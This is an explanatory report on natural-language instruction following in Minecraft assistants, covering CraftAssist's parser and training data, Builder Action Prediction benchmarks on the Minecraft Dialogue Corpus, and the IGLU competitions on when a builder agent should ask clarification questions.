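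### Where the training sentences came from

A parser needs examples of sentences paired with the correct trees. Jernite and colleagues generated most of theirs with 3,900 templates. One template combines a verb of movement, an optional phrase such as "a little" and a direction, and might produce "go a little to the left" and its tree. Because the templates generate both the sentence and the tree, nobody has to label anything, and the supply of examples is practically unlimited. The group used lines of film dialogue as examples of messages that call for no action.

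Template sentences don't sound much like what people say, so the group paid crowd workers to reword some of them in natural English. A rewording with the same meaning keeps the same tree structure, so workers only had to highlight the words in their new sentence that corresponded to the highlighted words in the old one.

For the other two sets, people made up their own commands. For the "prompts", workers read a description of the assistant's abilities, sometimes with pictures, and wrote instructions. For the in-game set, workers played with the assistant for ten minutes and could ask it for anything, without being told what it could do. These sentences had no trees, so other workers supplied them by answering multiple-choice questions such as "What action is being instructed?" Three people labelled each sentence, and the group kept it only if at least two produced exactly the same tree.

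The three papers on CraftAssist give different counts. The third, *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (Srinet, Jernite and colleagues, 2020), drops the templates and rewordings.

| Type of sentence | Jernite and colleagues (2019) | Gray and colleagues (2019) | Srinet and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from templates | 800,000 for training | 800,000 | None |
| Reworded by crowd workers | About 32,000 | 25,402 | None |
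| Invented from a description | 1,265 | 2,513 | 4,532 |
| Typed during play | 817 | 708 | 2,161 |

Facebook AI says the assistant's house-building is based on the 2,586 recorded houses, although these contain no instructions. Crowd workers labelled the parts of 2,050 of these houses, using 1,038 labels, to train the network that distinguishes walls from roofs.

### Nearly perfect on templates, poor with players

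Jernite and colleagues counted a parse as correct only if every node in the tree was right. They trained each of the three networks with three different mixes of examples, which gives nine results for each kind of sentence:

| Test sentences (2019 parsing paper) | Exactly correct parses |
|---|---|
| Generated from templates | 97.5–98.7% |
| Reworded by crowd workers | 70.9–80.7% |
| Invented from a description | 15.9–19.6% |
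| Typed during play | 23.1–46.5% |

The parser learned the templates almost perfectly, but it parsed fewer than half of real players' messages correctly. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Training on 800,000 template sentences taught the parser to reverse the program that generated them, but players phrase their messages differently.

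The rewordings show the same effect on a smaller scale. In early experiments, parsers trained only on templates got at most 40% of reworded sentences right. Training only on about 30,000 rewordings raised this to as much as 65%, and training on both raised it to around 80%. But the rewordings began as templates, so they make the same requests.

Players also spent much of their time telling the assistant to build, while the other sets had a different balance of actions. When the group adjusted the training examples to match the balance in real play, SentenceRec's score on in-game messages rose from 25.5% to 46.5%, so a good part of the gap came from how often each action occurred. Adjusting the examples to match the prompts hardly improved the results on prompts, where the wording and the requests themselves seem to have been the main obstacle.

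Of the 817 in-game messages, 112 asked for an action outside the grammar, so the parser had no correct output for them. The best SentenceRec model treated 61 of these as requiring no action, but parsed the other 51 as something else, including six as commands to destroy an object. A player would probably prefer no action to a wrong one. Of the 113 messages that called for no action, the parser mistook 11 for orders to build.

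The model did even worse on questions and teaching, though the samples are small. It recognised only 12 of 52 questions and treated 36 as requiring no reply. Seven messages gave an object a name or description, and it recognised only one. The database could store new tags, but the parser mostly failed to detect when a player was offering one. This may be the most serious weakness in the 2019 results, because the project's long-term aim was an assistant that learns from its users.

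### Real commands in place of templates

For the 2020 version, Srinet and colleagues collected 6,693 commands that people had written without templates. They held back 1,000 for testing (650 prompts and 350 in-game messages) and trained on the remaining 5,693. They repeated this with five different splits of the data. They also revised the grammar so that one message could contain several actions, as in "spawn 30 cows and build a 15 by 15 fence".

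| Parser (2020 version) | All test commands | In-game | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceRec, trained from scratch | 50.1% | 64.2% | 42.5% |
| SentenceRec with pretrained language model | 59.6% | 76.0% | 50.7% |
| Sequence model with pretrained language model | 60.7% | 76.1% | 52.5% |

The first row is the most informative about distribution shift. A slightly modified SentenceRec, trained on fewer than 6,000 real commands, got 64.2% of in-game messages right, compared with at most 46.5% for the 2019 version trained on 800,000 generated sentences. On prompts, it more than doubled the earlier score. The grammar and test commands had also changed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the improvement is large.

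The other two parsers read the sentence with DistilBERT, a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which added roughly ten percentage points. The best parser writes out the tree one symbol at a time and relies less on built-in knowledge of the grammar. Its lead over the second parser is too small to mean much, since results varied by more than three points between divisions of the data.

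In-game messages were still much easier to parse than prompts. They were shorter, averaging 3.4 words against 7.3. For example, one worker wrote "hey bot can you dig a 5 by 5 hole for me" and a player typed "dig a 5 x 5 hole", which has the same tree. In-game trees were also smaller, averaging 4.9 nodes against 6.7. The parser got 76.1% of in-game trees right. If every node were equally difficult, it would get about 69% of prompt trees right, but it got only 52.5%, so tree size alone can't explain the gap.

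Srinet and colleagues examined 363 errors. In 199 of them, the tree had the right structure but a mistake at an endpoint. Others attached a location to the wrong part of the command. In "destroy the hut near the big tree", for example, the tree has to show that the location describes the hut and not the place where the assistant should stand. Commands to repeat something were also difficult, because people can describe when to stop in many ways.

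The parser can produce several candidate trees, ranked by probability. For in-game messages, the correct tree was among the top two 83.8% of the time and among the top fifteen 90.6% of the time. Asking the player to choose between the two most probable interpretations would fix at most about 8% of messages.

These scores measure agreement with crowd workers, who often disagreed. All three workers produced the same tree for only 2,872 of the 6,693 commands, or 43%. Some of the accepted trees are incomplete. The published parse of the hut command leaves out the big tree, so a parser that copied it exactly would give the assistant no way to choose between two huts. "Move north for 5 minutes" becomes a command to move forwards because the grammar has no compass directions.

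A correct parse also doesn't mean that the assistant can do what the player asked. "Fill the entire tub with pepsi" has a valid parse tree, but Minecraft has no Pepsi block. The 2020 data includes a label for actions outside the grammar, which applies to about 14% of commands, so a parser can be marked correct for recognising a request that the assistant can't carry out. The 76% figure doesn't estimate how often players got the result they wanted, and none of the three papers reports this.

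### Modular or end-to-end?

The most obvious advantage of a modular design is easier debugging. If the assistant walks to the wrong house, a programmer can check the action dictionary, then the memory search, then the path. With one large network, the programmer sees only the message and the wrong step. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022) later used the modular design to have crowd workers trace errors to particular parts, which were then retrained.

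Training data for a modular system is also easier to collect. A worker can label "dig a hole" with a few clicks, while an end-to-end system would need recordings of someone carrying out the command in enough different worlds to show what stays the same. Gray and colleagues also point out that their scripts can generate such recordings in bulk, so the modular system is useful even to researchers who prefer a single network. Completing the task specified in an action dictionary could also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, without the ambiguity of the original sentence.

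Another hope was that the parser could be moved to a new setting by rewriting the scripts behind it. Pratik and colleagues reused the parser's design for their robot, but they had to extend the grammar and training data to cover actions such as grasping, and train the parser further.

The main drawback is that errors compound. If the parser is right 76% of the time and the memory search finds the right object 90% of the time, and the two fail independently, the assistant gets only 68% of commands that need both right, even if its movements are flawless. (The 90% is an assumption, since Gray and colleagues don't measure the search.) Each part also receives only what the previous part passes on. The parser has no access to the world, so it can't check whether "build the house" means a new house of a familiar kind or a copy of one standing nearby. In the 2019 tests, SentenceRec misclassified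 16% of references to existing objects as descriptions of new ones. A network that received the sentence and the surroundings together would at least have the information to tell them apart, and Gray and colleagues planned to remove the strict separation between the parser and the world.

The grammar imposes a harder limit, and here the critics of scripted assistants have a point. To add an ability, programmers have to add a structure to the action dictionary, write code that handles it and collect new training examples. Until they do, better parsing can't supply the missing ability. Any player would understand ordinary requests like "move the rabbit into the box" and "please change the barn to a shop", but both fall outside the 2020 grammar.

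Results from outside Minecraft don't settle the argument. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) compares the best modular and end-to-end systems in that year's competitions for agents in simulated environments. In one challenge, where an agent has to find an object of a given type in an unfamiliar building, the best system of each kind scored 60. The paper suggests that long tasks are especially hard for networks trained end-to-end by reinforcement learning alone, because the number of possibilities to explore grows exponentially with the task's length. This supports scripting a walk of several hundred steps, but has less bearing on whether a system should force every sentence into a fixed grammar.

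The modular design was the more practical choice for an assistant in 2019. In the first parsing paper, the group had only 817 labelled messages from real play, far too few to train one network for everything from language to block placement. But the design relied on a grammar that limited the parser to a dozen or so actions. The language models that later took over the parser's job could write programs without that limit.

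## Can an assistant follow a conversation while it builds?

CraftAssist's parser translates one chat message at a time, and its developers scored each message separately. But people who build together give part of an instruction, watch what happens, correct it, and go on with something like "now the same on the other side", which makes sense only to someone who saw the first side. Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier (2019), in *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft*, recorded pairs of people talking this way. Researchers have since used the recordings, known as the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, to test whether a model can replace the person who places the blocks.

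### Two players and one hidden structure

Each game has an Architect and a Builder. Only the Architect sees the target, a structure of coloured blocks, and must explain it to the Builder in text chat. The Architect can move around and watch the work, but is invisible and can't touch the blocks. The Builder has twenty blocks in each of six colours and a building area 11 cells long, 11 wide and 9 high. The pair has finished when the Builder's copy matches the target, wherever it stands in the area and whichever of four ways it faces. The game is partly inspired by the HCRC Map Task of 1991, in which one person guides another along a route although their maps differ. The IGLU competitions later adopted the two roles and their names, as *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (2021) acknowledges.

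Forty students with varying experience of Minecraft played in 90-minute sessions over three weeks. The researchers asked them to communicate naturally but avoid idle chat, and asked Architects not to overwhelm their partners with instructions. A modified version of Malmo saved the game's state whenever the Builder placed or removed a block or either player sent a message. Each saved state contains the conversation so far, the blocks, the Builder's position and direction of view, and screenshots from both players' viewpoints.

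The corpus contains 509 games and 15,926 messages. The games use 150 targets, which range from 6 to 68 blocks. An average game lasted eight and a half minutes, during which the Architect sent 22.5 messages and the Builder 8.2, most only a few words long. The Builder placed or removed a block 49.5 times, although the average target has only 23.5 blocks.

Some of the extra moves come from mistakes, and others come from making floating blocks. Each new block must attach to something, so to make a floating block, the Builder places a temporary block, attaches the desired block to it, and then removes the temporary one. This is necessary for 53.6% of the targets. Some Architects dictated every step, while others just asked for a floating block and assumed the Builder knew how to make one.

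### "Good repeat to make a third step"

*BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a game in which the pair has laid out a V of yellow blocks and is adding orange steps. The Builder isn't sure where the steps should go and asks "extended?" The Architect replies "not really" and explains that the first step should be in line with the yellow blocks, and the Builder takes some blocks away. Once the first step is right, the Architect asks for an orange block on top of "the second orange", and then tells the Builder to delete the second orange. This leaves the upper block floating as the second step. The Architect then writes "good repeat to make a third step".

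That message gives no colour, number or position, so the Builder has to work them out from the blocks. The first two steps are at (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), where the middle number is the height, so each step is one cell higher and one cell further along than the last. The third belongs at (0, 3, 2), where it has nothing to attach to. The human Builder put a temporary block at (1, 3, 2), attached the new step to it, then removed the temporary block.

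Almost every phrase in this exchange depends on what the pair has just built. "The second orange" refers to one block before the deletion and another after it. *MDC-R* (2025), a version of the corpus that also marks what each expression refers to, describes references to actions, objects and abstract shapes that develop, and sometimes change, as the structure grows. Players also invented names. One Architect described a target as "a heart that looks diseased", and another named a shape an "r-window" and used the word for the rest of the game. The game doesn't display coordinates, so Architects usually give directions from the Builder's point of view, and "left" changes its meaning whenever the Builder turns round.

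The two players can type at any time, and they often do so while the Builder is placing blocks. In one game, the Architect adds "so it will look like a v" after the Builder has started. In another, from *Nebula* (Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher, 2024), the Builder places a yellow block beside a column, asks "there?" and then keeps moving it.

Corrections are common. Narayan-Chen and colleagues had three former players classify 100 Architect messages, and 23 corrected or clarified something. Only 47 gave an instruction, so a parser trained only on commands could do little with more than half of what an Architect types.

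### Predicting the Builder's next moves

*Learning to Execute Instructions in a Minecraft Dialogue* (Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier, 2020) turned the recordings into a test called Builder Action Prediction. It split each game at every point where the Builder starts to place or remove blocks. At each of these points, a model receives the conversation and actions so far, the blocks already standing, and the Builder's position and direction of view. The model must predict the sequence of placements and removals the human Builder made before the next message.

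In each action, the Builder either places a block of one of six colours in a cell or removes what is there. That allows seven actions in each of the area's 1,089 cells, or 7,623 possible actions at every step. A typical answer contains about four actions. The games yielded 3,709 examples for training and 1,616 for the final test, with different target structures in each set.

In the group's own end-to-end model, a recurrent network processed the text, another network processed the grid of blocks, and together they generated the actions one by one. Information about the Builder's past actions and viewpoint improved the model's predictions significantly, but it still scored only about 21 out of 100.

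The score compares net actions, which are those left after cancelling every placement that the Builder later undoes. In the orange staircase, the three actions reduce to one net action, placing an orange block at (0, 3, 2). This simplification is sensible because the temporary block could have been any colour and gone in several places. It also means that a Builder isn't penalised for putting a block in the wrong cell and immediately removing it.

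Suppose the human's net actions are four placements and the model makes five, of which three have the right colour and cell. F1 combines precision and recall as in the IGLU grid world, but here they count net actions instead of blocks:

$$P = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60 \qquad R = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

For the published scores, researchers add up the counts over the whole test before doing this calculation, and usually multiply the result by 100. A turn with twenty blocks therefore counts for much more than a turn with one. A score of 50 doesn't mean the model carried out half of the instructions correctly.

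### A correct tower can score zero

An action counts only if the cell matches exactly, so the penalty for building a structure one cell off depends on the direction of the shift. If the human builds a red tower three blocks high and the model builds the same tower one cell to the side, no blocks match and the model scores zero. If the human builds a row of three blocks and the model shifts it one cell along its length, two blocks still match and the model scores 0.67.

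Actions that earn no credit are often not mistakes. If the Architect asks for a tower in a corner, all four corners are correct, but only the one the human Builder chose earns credit. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the score treats vague instructions as if they were precise. The score is also stricter than the game, which accepts a finished copy anywhere in the building area.

Interruptions create a different problem, because every message ends one test item and begins another. In the "there?" game, the Architect had asked for the yellow block at "the 3rd block from the ground". The Builder put it at height 4 and asked "there?", which ended the item. Blocks on the ground have height 1, so a model that followed the instruction literally would choose height 3 and score zero. After the question, the Builder tried height 3 and then went back to 4, so the four later actions in the published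 excerpt cancel out. A model can hardly learn what the Architect wanted from this example.

### Cleaning up the test

To find out how common such problems are, Jayannavar and colleagues had ten computer science students and one author examine the test items. The annotators judged whether the conversation made clear what to build and where, and whether the human Builder had then built it correctly.

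In 418 of the 1,616 items, the conversation didn't determine the Builder's next move. An Architect might ask for a rectangle "to the right of that" without giving its size or colour, so the Builder had to guess. Or the Builder might start moving blocks before any new instruction. In other items the instruction was clear but the structure was wrong, because the Builder had made a mistake or stopped halfway when a message arrived. If the Builder fixed the structure in the following turns, the group used the corrected version as the answer. This repaired 149 items, but another 43 couldn't be repaired. The new test, BAP v2, excludes those 43 and the 418 unclear items, leaving 1,155.

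The old test therefore accepted only one answer in hundreds of cases where the Architect hadn't yet given enough information to determine it. Removing these cases makes the score more trustworthy but also narrows what it measures. An instruction with no size or colour should prompt a question, but BAP v2 no longer contains any such instructions, so a model that always guesses isn't penalised for failing to ask. *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (Shi, Feng and Lipani, 2022) had already made the choice between acting and asking a separate task on the same corpus.

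BAP v2 also has a fairer score for 84 items in which the area is still empty and the Architect hasn't said exactly where to start. This score shifts the model's structure across the ground and rotates it in quarter turns to find the closest match with the human's structure, then calculates F1. All other items keep the strict rule. The annotators found that once some blocks are standing, a clear instruction nearly always has a single correct result.

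With the new items and the new rule, the unchanged 2020 network's score rose from about 21 to 27.3. It scored 53.2 when the area was empty but only 24.2 when the area already contained blocks, which is the usual case and the one where the model has to relate the words to what was built earlier.

### Language models as Builders

Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote each game as plain text, with the messages and actions in order, and trained a language model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to continue the text with the next actions. They used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. Their model, Nebula, scored 39.2 on the original test, nearly twice as much as the 2020 network. Two older Llama models trained the same way scored 32.6 and 33.8, so the choice of language model mattered.

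Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation*, reached almost the same result without training a model on the corpus. They rewrote the Builder's actions as lines of code, such as `place(color='green', x=0, y=1, z=4)`, and had GPT-4 write the next lines with worked examples in its prompt. Jayannavar and colleagues give the method's score as 39.0. The 0.2 difference between the two results is too small to favour either method.

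Nebula's text leaves out where the Builder is standing and which way they are facing, which any human Builder knows. Without this information, the model can only guess what "left" means from earlier moves. Jayannavar and colleagues added the position and viewing angle to the text as numbers. They also wrote programs that generate simple conversations full of phrases such as "behind the last block" and "going to the left of you", with the correct actions for each. These conversations supplied about 37,600 extra training examples.

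| What the Llama model learned from | F1 on BAP v2 |
|---|---|
| Recorded games only (Nebula) | 47.0 |
| Recorded games, with the Builder's position | 47.6 |
| Recorded and generated games | 47.8 |
| Recorded and generated games, with the Builder's position | 52.5 |
| The same, with a list of the blocks now standing (Llama-CRAFTS) | 53.0 |

Neither addition helped much by itself. The model apparently needs many clear examples to learn how a viewing angle such as −6.5 degrees relates to "left" in a grid of coordinates, and the few thousand recorded turns don't contain enough of them. The generated conversations do, but they help little unless the model is also given the direction the Builder is facing.

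The group also scored each model on parts of the task. Each column in the table below adds a requirement to the previous one, so the drop between columns shows where the models lose points. For the arrangement column, the program slides and turns the model's blocks to find the best fit in every item, whereas the fairer score does this only when the area is empty.

| Model (F1 on BAP v2) | Right number of placements and removals | Colours also right | Arrangement also right | Exact position also right (overall score) |
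|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 network | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.3 | 27.3 |
| Nebula | 80.4 | 79.2 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Llama-CRAFTS | 82.4 | 81.2 | 62.4 | 53.0 |

Colour errors account for very little of the loss. Jayannavar and colleagues identify spatial reasoning as the main bottleneck, and the table supports this, since arrangement and position together lower Llama-CRAFTS's score by 28 points. But the model also loses almost 18 points by placing or removing the wrong number of blocks. Its advantage over Nebula is mostly in the step from correct arrangement to exact position, where it loses 9.4 points and Nebula loses 12.8, as one would expect from a model that has learned which way the Builder is facing. It is hardly better than Nebula at arranging blocks relative to one another.

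Individual errors can look worse than the averages suggest. When an Architect asked for the four corners of an orange ring to be removed, Nebula removed only three, along with many blocks that should have stayed. Another Architect wanted a red block one cell below and to the left of the last one. Nebula placed one red block two cells down but not to the left, which scored full marks for number and colour but zero overall. Llama-CRAFTS got both instructions right.

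### Do simpler instructions help?

The F1 score is a weak measure of what a model has learned, so Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested Nebula on 1,368 artificial instructions such as "Build a 3 × 3 red square". A program checked whether the result was a square, so any correct version passed. Nebula always built towers and rows correctly, built squares correctly 59% of the time, and never built a diamond, a shape that rarely occurs in the corpus. When the instruction named a corner, an edge or the centre and Nebula built the right shape, it chose a correct location in only 38% of cases, even though any of the four corners counted as "a corner".

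In a companion test, one structure was already standing and Nebula had to add or remove a block. It succeeded 80% of the time overall but only 7.5% of the time when the new block should not touch the structure. When it got "on top of" instructions wrong, it had usually added several blocks instead of one.

Further training on some of the artificial examples fixed several of these faults. Success with "not touching" rose to 98%, and with squares to 89%. But Nebula's score on the recorded games went from 39.2 to 39.1, so the training didn't measurably improve its ability to follow a conversation. Jayannavar and colleagues object that the artificial examples contain no dialogue and never use "left" or "right". Their own generated conversations, which have both, did raise the score on real games. The comparison isn't exact, since they used far more examples and added the Builder's position.

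Training on messy human conversations did not prepare Nebula well for tidy, generated ones. It scored between 31.9 and 49.5 on the three sets of generated conversations, and on two of them it did worse than on real games. Llama-CRAFTS, which was trained on the same kind of generated conversation, scored between 82.2 and 92.3.

### How much of the conversation matters?

The 2020 network took as input the latest instruction, the one before it and the actions in between, while Nebula takes everything from the start of the game. Chaturvedi and colleagues also tried selecting the input by discourse structure, meaning how each message or action relates to earlier ones. For example, a message may correct an action, elaborate on an instruction or move on to the next job.

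They took these relations from the Minecraft Structured Dialogue Corpus, in which Thompson and colleagues had labelled them for the recorded games. The labels divide a game into what the paper calls narrative arcs. An arc starts with a new instruction and includes all the questions, answers, corrections and rebuilding that follow, until the Builder has done what the Architect wanted. For example, a single arc would include the Architect asking for a row, the Builder putting it in the wrong place and asking whether it is right, and the Architect saying no. The 2020 network reads only a short stretch of the game, which might begin after the Architect's original request.

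A version of Nebula trained on the current arc and a list of the blocks already standing scored 38.0, compared with 39.2 for the version that reads the whole game. The arc therefore seems to contain nearly everything the model can use. On the 254 test items where the arc is longer than the 2020 network's short stretch, the arc model scored 34.9 with the whole arc and 31.1 with only the short stretch.

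Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the arc is sufficient and necessary for predicting the actions. The near-equal scores support "sufficient", but "necessary" is too strong. The model kept most of its performance without the full arc, and some of the loss may have come from a kind of input it hadn't trained on. Human annotators also supplied the arcs, whereas an assistant in a live game would have to find them during the conversation, using a parser that makes mistakes.

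So far, discourse structure has done more to shorten the model's input than to improve its accuracy. It shows which earlier messages the model can safely ignore, which helps when a game is too long to process in full. In the other 84% of the test items, the arc was no longer than the short stretch that the 2020 network already used.

### Which scores can be compared?

The following results come from the same recorded games, but the two columns use different items and different rules.

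| Model | Original test, strict F1 | BAP v2, fairer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 network | About 21 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 with worked examples (Kranti and colleagues) | 39.0 | Not reported |
| Nebula | 39.2 | 47.0 |
| Llama-CRAFTS | Not reported | 53.0 |

Scores can be compared only within a column. When Jayannavar and colleagues retrained Nebula by the original method, it scored almost eight points higher on the new test than on the old one. That difference is larger than Llama-CRAFTS's six-point lead over Nebula. Comparing Llama-CRAFTS's 53.0 with GPT-4's 39.0 would therefore overstate the models' progress, because much of the gap comes from the change in the test. The papers also count the games differently (509 in the original description, 547 in the two language-model papers of 2024), but all of them reserve 137 games for testing.

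Madge and Poesio (2024), in *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, report 37.6% for GPT-4. They gave the model the rules of the grid and an instruction, without solved examples, and asked for coordinates and colours in a fixed format. The figure is close to the other results but not comparable with them, because it measures accuracy on data from IGLU, where the competition's own baseline reaches 27.1%. Most IGLU instructions stand alone and use compass directions, so the model doesn't need to know which way anyone is facing. The smaller open models in the study scored as low as 6.3%, partly because they often broke the required format and the program discards such replies. Shi and colleagues' results aren't comparable either, because their model predicts one action at a time.

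*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for building from engineering requirements, cites Nebula, the GPT-4 study and BAP v2 as the recent work on Builder Action Prediction with text-only language models. All three rely on GPT-4 or small Llama models, which were much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Their scores show how hard the task was for those models but can't show how well a current one would do.

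### Somebody else's mistakes

These tests run every model on games that two people have already finished. The model predicts one turn, and then the program replaces its blocks with the human Builder's before the next turn. If the model builds a staircase in the wrong direction, the staircase is correct again when the Architect asks for another step.

The test games contain about twelve turns each. If a model got 90% of turns exactly right (an assumed figure) and its errors were independent, it would complete only 28% of games without a mistake. Jayannavar and colleagues warn that errors might cascade in live play, so they pay particular attention to how well a model begins a game. For example, a misplaced first block would shift everything the Architect later describes as "next to that one".

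A live game could also be easier than the test. If a model put a tower one cell too far to the left, a real Architect would say so and the model could move it, but the recorded Architect can't react to the model. A message such as "too much overlap unfortunately" is about what the human Builder did, and it wouldn't apply if the model had built the shape correctly. The tests do check whether a model can use corrections, but only of another Builder's mistakes.

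The model also never has to decide when to act, because each test item comes from a point in the recording where a human Builder placed or removed a block. The human Builder had to judge whether the Architect had finished speaking, and whether to wait or say something first. That judgment is a large part of the Builder's job when the Architect adds "so it will look like a v" halfway through.

The test is still useful, because a model that can't predict a sensible next move from a perfect record of the game is unlikely to do better when it has to build on its own errors. Replaying recordings is also easy and gives every model the same test. Jayannavar and colleagues describe single-turn prediction as a first step towards an agent that can play a whole game with a person. But an F1 of 53 doesn't show what share of structures such a pair would finish, or how many corrections the person would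 have to type. Madge and Poesio built a web platform where people can play with their language-model agents, although the accuracy they report for the builder still comes from prerecorded instructions.

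## When should an assistant ask instead of guessing?

If an Architect asks for a rectangle without giving its size, the Builder can guess or ask. Jayannavar and colleagues removed such instructions from their test, but an assistant in a live game will keep receiving them. Asking takes up the player's time, but so does repairing a wrong guess.

### The price of a question

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a wrong guess costs ten actions to repair and a question costs the equivalent of two. If the assistant's guess would be wrong with probability $p$, guessing costs $10p$ actions on average. Asking costs two, provided the answer settles the matter. Asking is therefore cheaper when

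$$10p > 2, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.2$$

An assistant that is 90% sure of the player's meaning should start building, while one that sees two equally likely meanings should ask.

An assistant should ask when its chance of error is greater than the effort of asking divided by the effort of fixing a mistake. If a question takes as much effort as two actions and rebuilding the wrong house would take a hundred, an assistant told to "destroy the house" should ask when its chance of error is above 2%. But if it places a single block in the wrong cell and the player immediately points this out, the repair takes only two actions, so asking first never saves effort.

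If only half of the answers would prevent the mistake, a question saves half as much on average, and the threshold for asking doubles to 40%. The calculation also treats the tenth question as no more of a burden than the first, although a player who has already answered nine may be losing patience. A player who is busy building a roof has to stop to read the message, which may be more disruptive than typing the reply. But one answer can clarify several later instructions. Sometimes the assistant can also find out what it needs by watching the player instead of asking.

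The assistant also has to estimate $p$, and it may be confident in the wrong interpretation. CraftAssist's programmers avoided this problem by deciding in advance which situations called for a question. The IGLU competitions, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 and 2022, tried to have models learn from examples when to ask.

### A Builder that couldn't ask

The organisers of IGLU 2021 divided the problem into writing the Architect's instructions, building without asking questions, and building with the option to ask. They considered the last too difficult and left it for later. The Builders in the first competition were therefore "silent" and worked only from a recorded conversation.

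The organisers' report on that year, *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, reports that no team beat the baseline for writing instructions. The winning Builder, from a team called Hybrid Intelligence, acted at random, except that it usually chose colours mentioned in the chat. Its completion rate, which measures how closely the finished grid matches the target, was 0.365. The runner-up, NeuroAI, predicted the target from the text and used reinforcement learning to train an agent to build it, but scored only 0.34. Three judges who watched videos of both agents also preferred Hybrid Intelligence's. Since a mostly random agent won, the entrants were still a long way from a Builder that follows a conversation.

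### Collecting questions from strangers

To learn when to ask, a model needs examples of instructions that made people ask. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset and software that the IGLU organisers produced for this purpose. The organisers recruited 230 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 15 dollars an hour. The workers used a version of CraftAssist's voxel world that runs in a web browser, so nobody had to set up a Minecraft server.

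One worker, the Architect, looked at a target structure and wrote an instruction. Another worker opened the same world later and either carried out the instruction or asked a question. Somebody else could then take the next turn as Architect, so workers didn't have to be online at the same time, as the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus had required. A compass on the ground let them write "north" instead of "left". The workers completed 127 games, with 811 instructions and 126 clarification questions.

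Collecting whole games was difficult to scale up, so the group reduced the procedure to a single exchange:

1. A worker received a half-finished structure from one of the games and built whatever they liked for a minute.
2. The same worker described what they had done, in the form of an instruction.
3. A second worker read the instruction and either carried it out or marked it as unclear and wrote a question.

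The workers produced 8,136 instructions this way and marked 1,056 of them, or 13%, as unclear. Including the games, the total is 8,947 instructions and 1,182 questions. Most of the questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which blocks to change. For example, one worker given the instruction "Destroy 2 purple blocks and then build 3 green blocks diagonally" asked which two purple blocks to destroy.

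### When to ask, what to ask and how to build

For the 2022 competition, the organisers used this data for two new tasks. In the first, a program reads an instruction and the state of the world and decides whether the instruction needs a question. In the second, it receives an unclear instruction and a list of questions that workers had written, and ranks them from most to least suitable. A separate task tested building from instructions. The retrospective on 2022, *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, gives the following scores:

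| Task in 2022 | Measure | Baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to ask | Average F1 for "clear" and "unclear" | 0.732 | 0.766 |
| Choosing a question | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.341 | 0.596 |
| Building | F1 on changed blocks | 0.150 | 0.254 |

Averaging the two F1 scores in the first task matters because most instructions are clear. A program that never asked would classify 87% of the dataset's test instructions correctly, but its average F1 score would be only 0.47.

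In the second task, a program earns 1 point if it ranks the worker's actual question first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, with no points below twentieth place. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these points over all the instructions. The best score, 0.596, is a little higher than the 0.5 a program would get by ranking the right question second every time.

The organisers wanted teams to work on both tasks, so they grouped the entries into bands by their F1 for deciding whether to ask, then ranked the teams within each band by how well they chose questions. The team craftsmanfly won with an F1 of 0.751 on the first task and a score of 0.596 on the second, although try1try did slightly better on the first. Nineteen teams beat the baseline for deciding whether to ask, but only ten beat it for choosing questions.

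The best teams used language models to represent the text and added information about the world, often by describing the colours and numbers of existing blocks in words. They also created extra training examples by swapping synonyms or colours, and some first trained their models on other building dialogues.

In *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (2023), Shi, Ramos and colleagues describe an entry that took third place on deciding whether to ask, with an F1 of 0.757. They adapted a network from *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, which had sorted the Builder's messages in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus into eight types. One part of the network processes the conversation, another processes the grid of blocks, and the two exchange information. The result hardly differed from the others, since every score on the leaderboard they published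 was between 0.751 and 0.766.

Shi and colleagues got their best results in choosing questions with BM25, a search formula that looks for shared words and gives rarer words more weight. They ranked questions that shared no words with the instruction from shortest to longest, because short questions tend to be general enough to fit many situations. This method scored 0.388. A neural network that compared meanings scored 0.222, and a second network that worked from a BM25 shortlist scored 0.306. The winning teams used better methods, but a program could beat the baseline without understanding much about the structure.

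The building task had the lowest scores. The winner, Brain Agent, was a single network trained by reinforcement learning, with a memory of earlier observations and a language model to represent the instruction. The runner-up, MHB-Pegasus, improved the part of the modular baseline that turns instructions into building commands. Its score for matching the correct commands rose from 0.3 to 0.95, but the F1 for building rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. Some of the improvement in command matching may be misleading, because the data the team used to check its best-performing model included variants of training examples. Clumsy movement may also account for some of the gap between the two improvements.

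### Who pays for a wrong build?

The workers who judged the instructions had little reason to weigh the trouble of asking against the risk of building the wrong thing, as a player would. Those who marked an instruction as unclear had to write a question but didn't have to build, and those who accepted it could build the wrong thing without having to repair it. The single-exchange procedure also has no step for answering questions, so the data can't show whether an answer would have led to a better structure.

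It isn't obvious whether this made workers ask too often or too rarely. Mohanty and colleagues had three people judge 100 of the instructions again, and their agreement was only "fair" on a standard measure. Inconsistent labels may partly explain why the leading programs scored so similarly. It might be more useful to label an instruction unclear when the second worker's structure differs from the first's.

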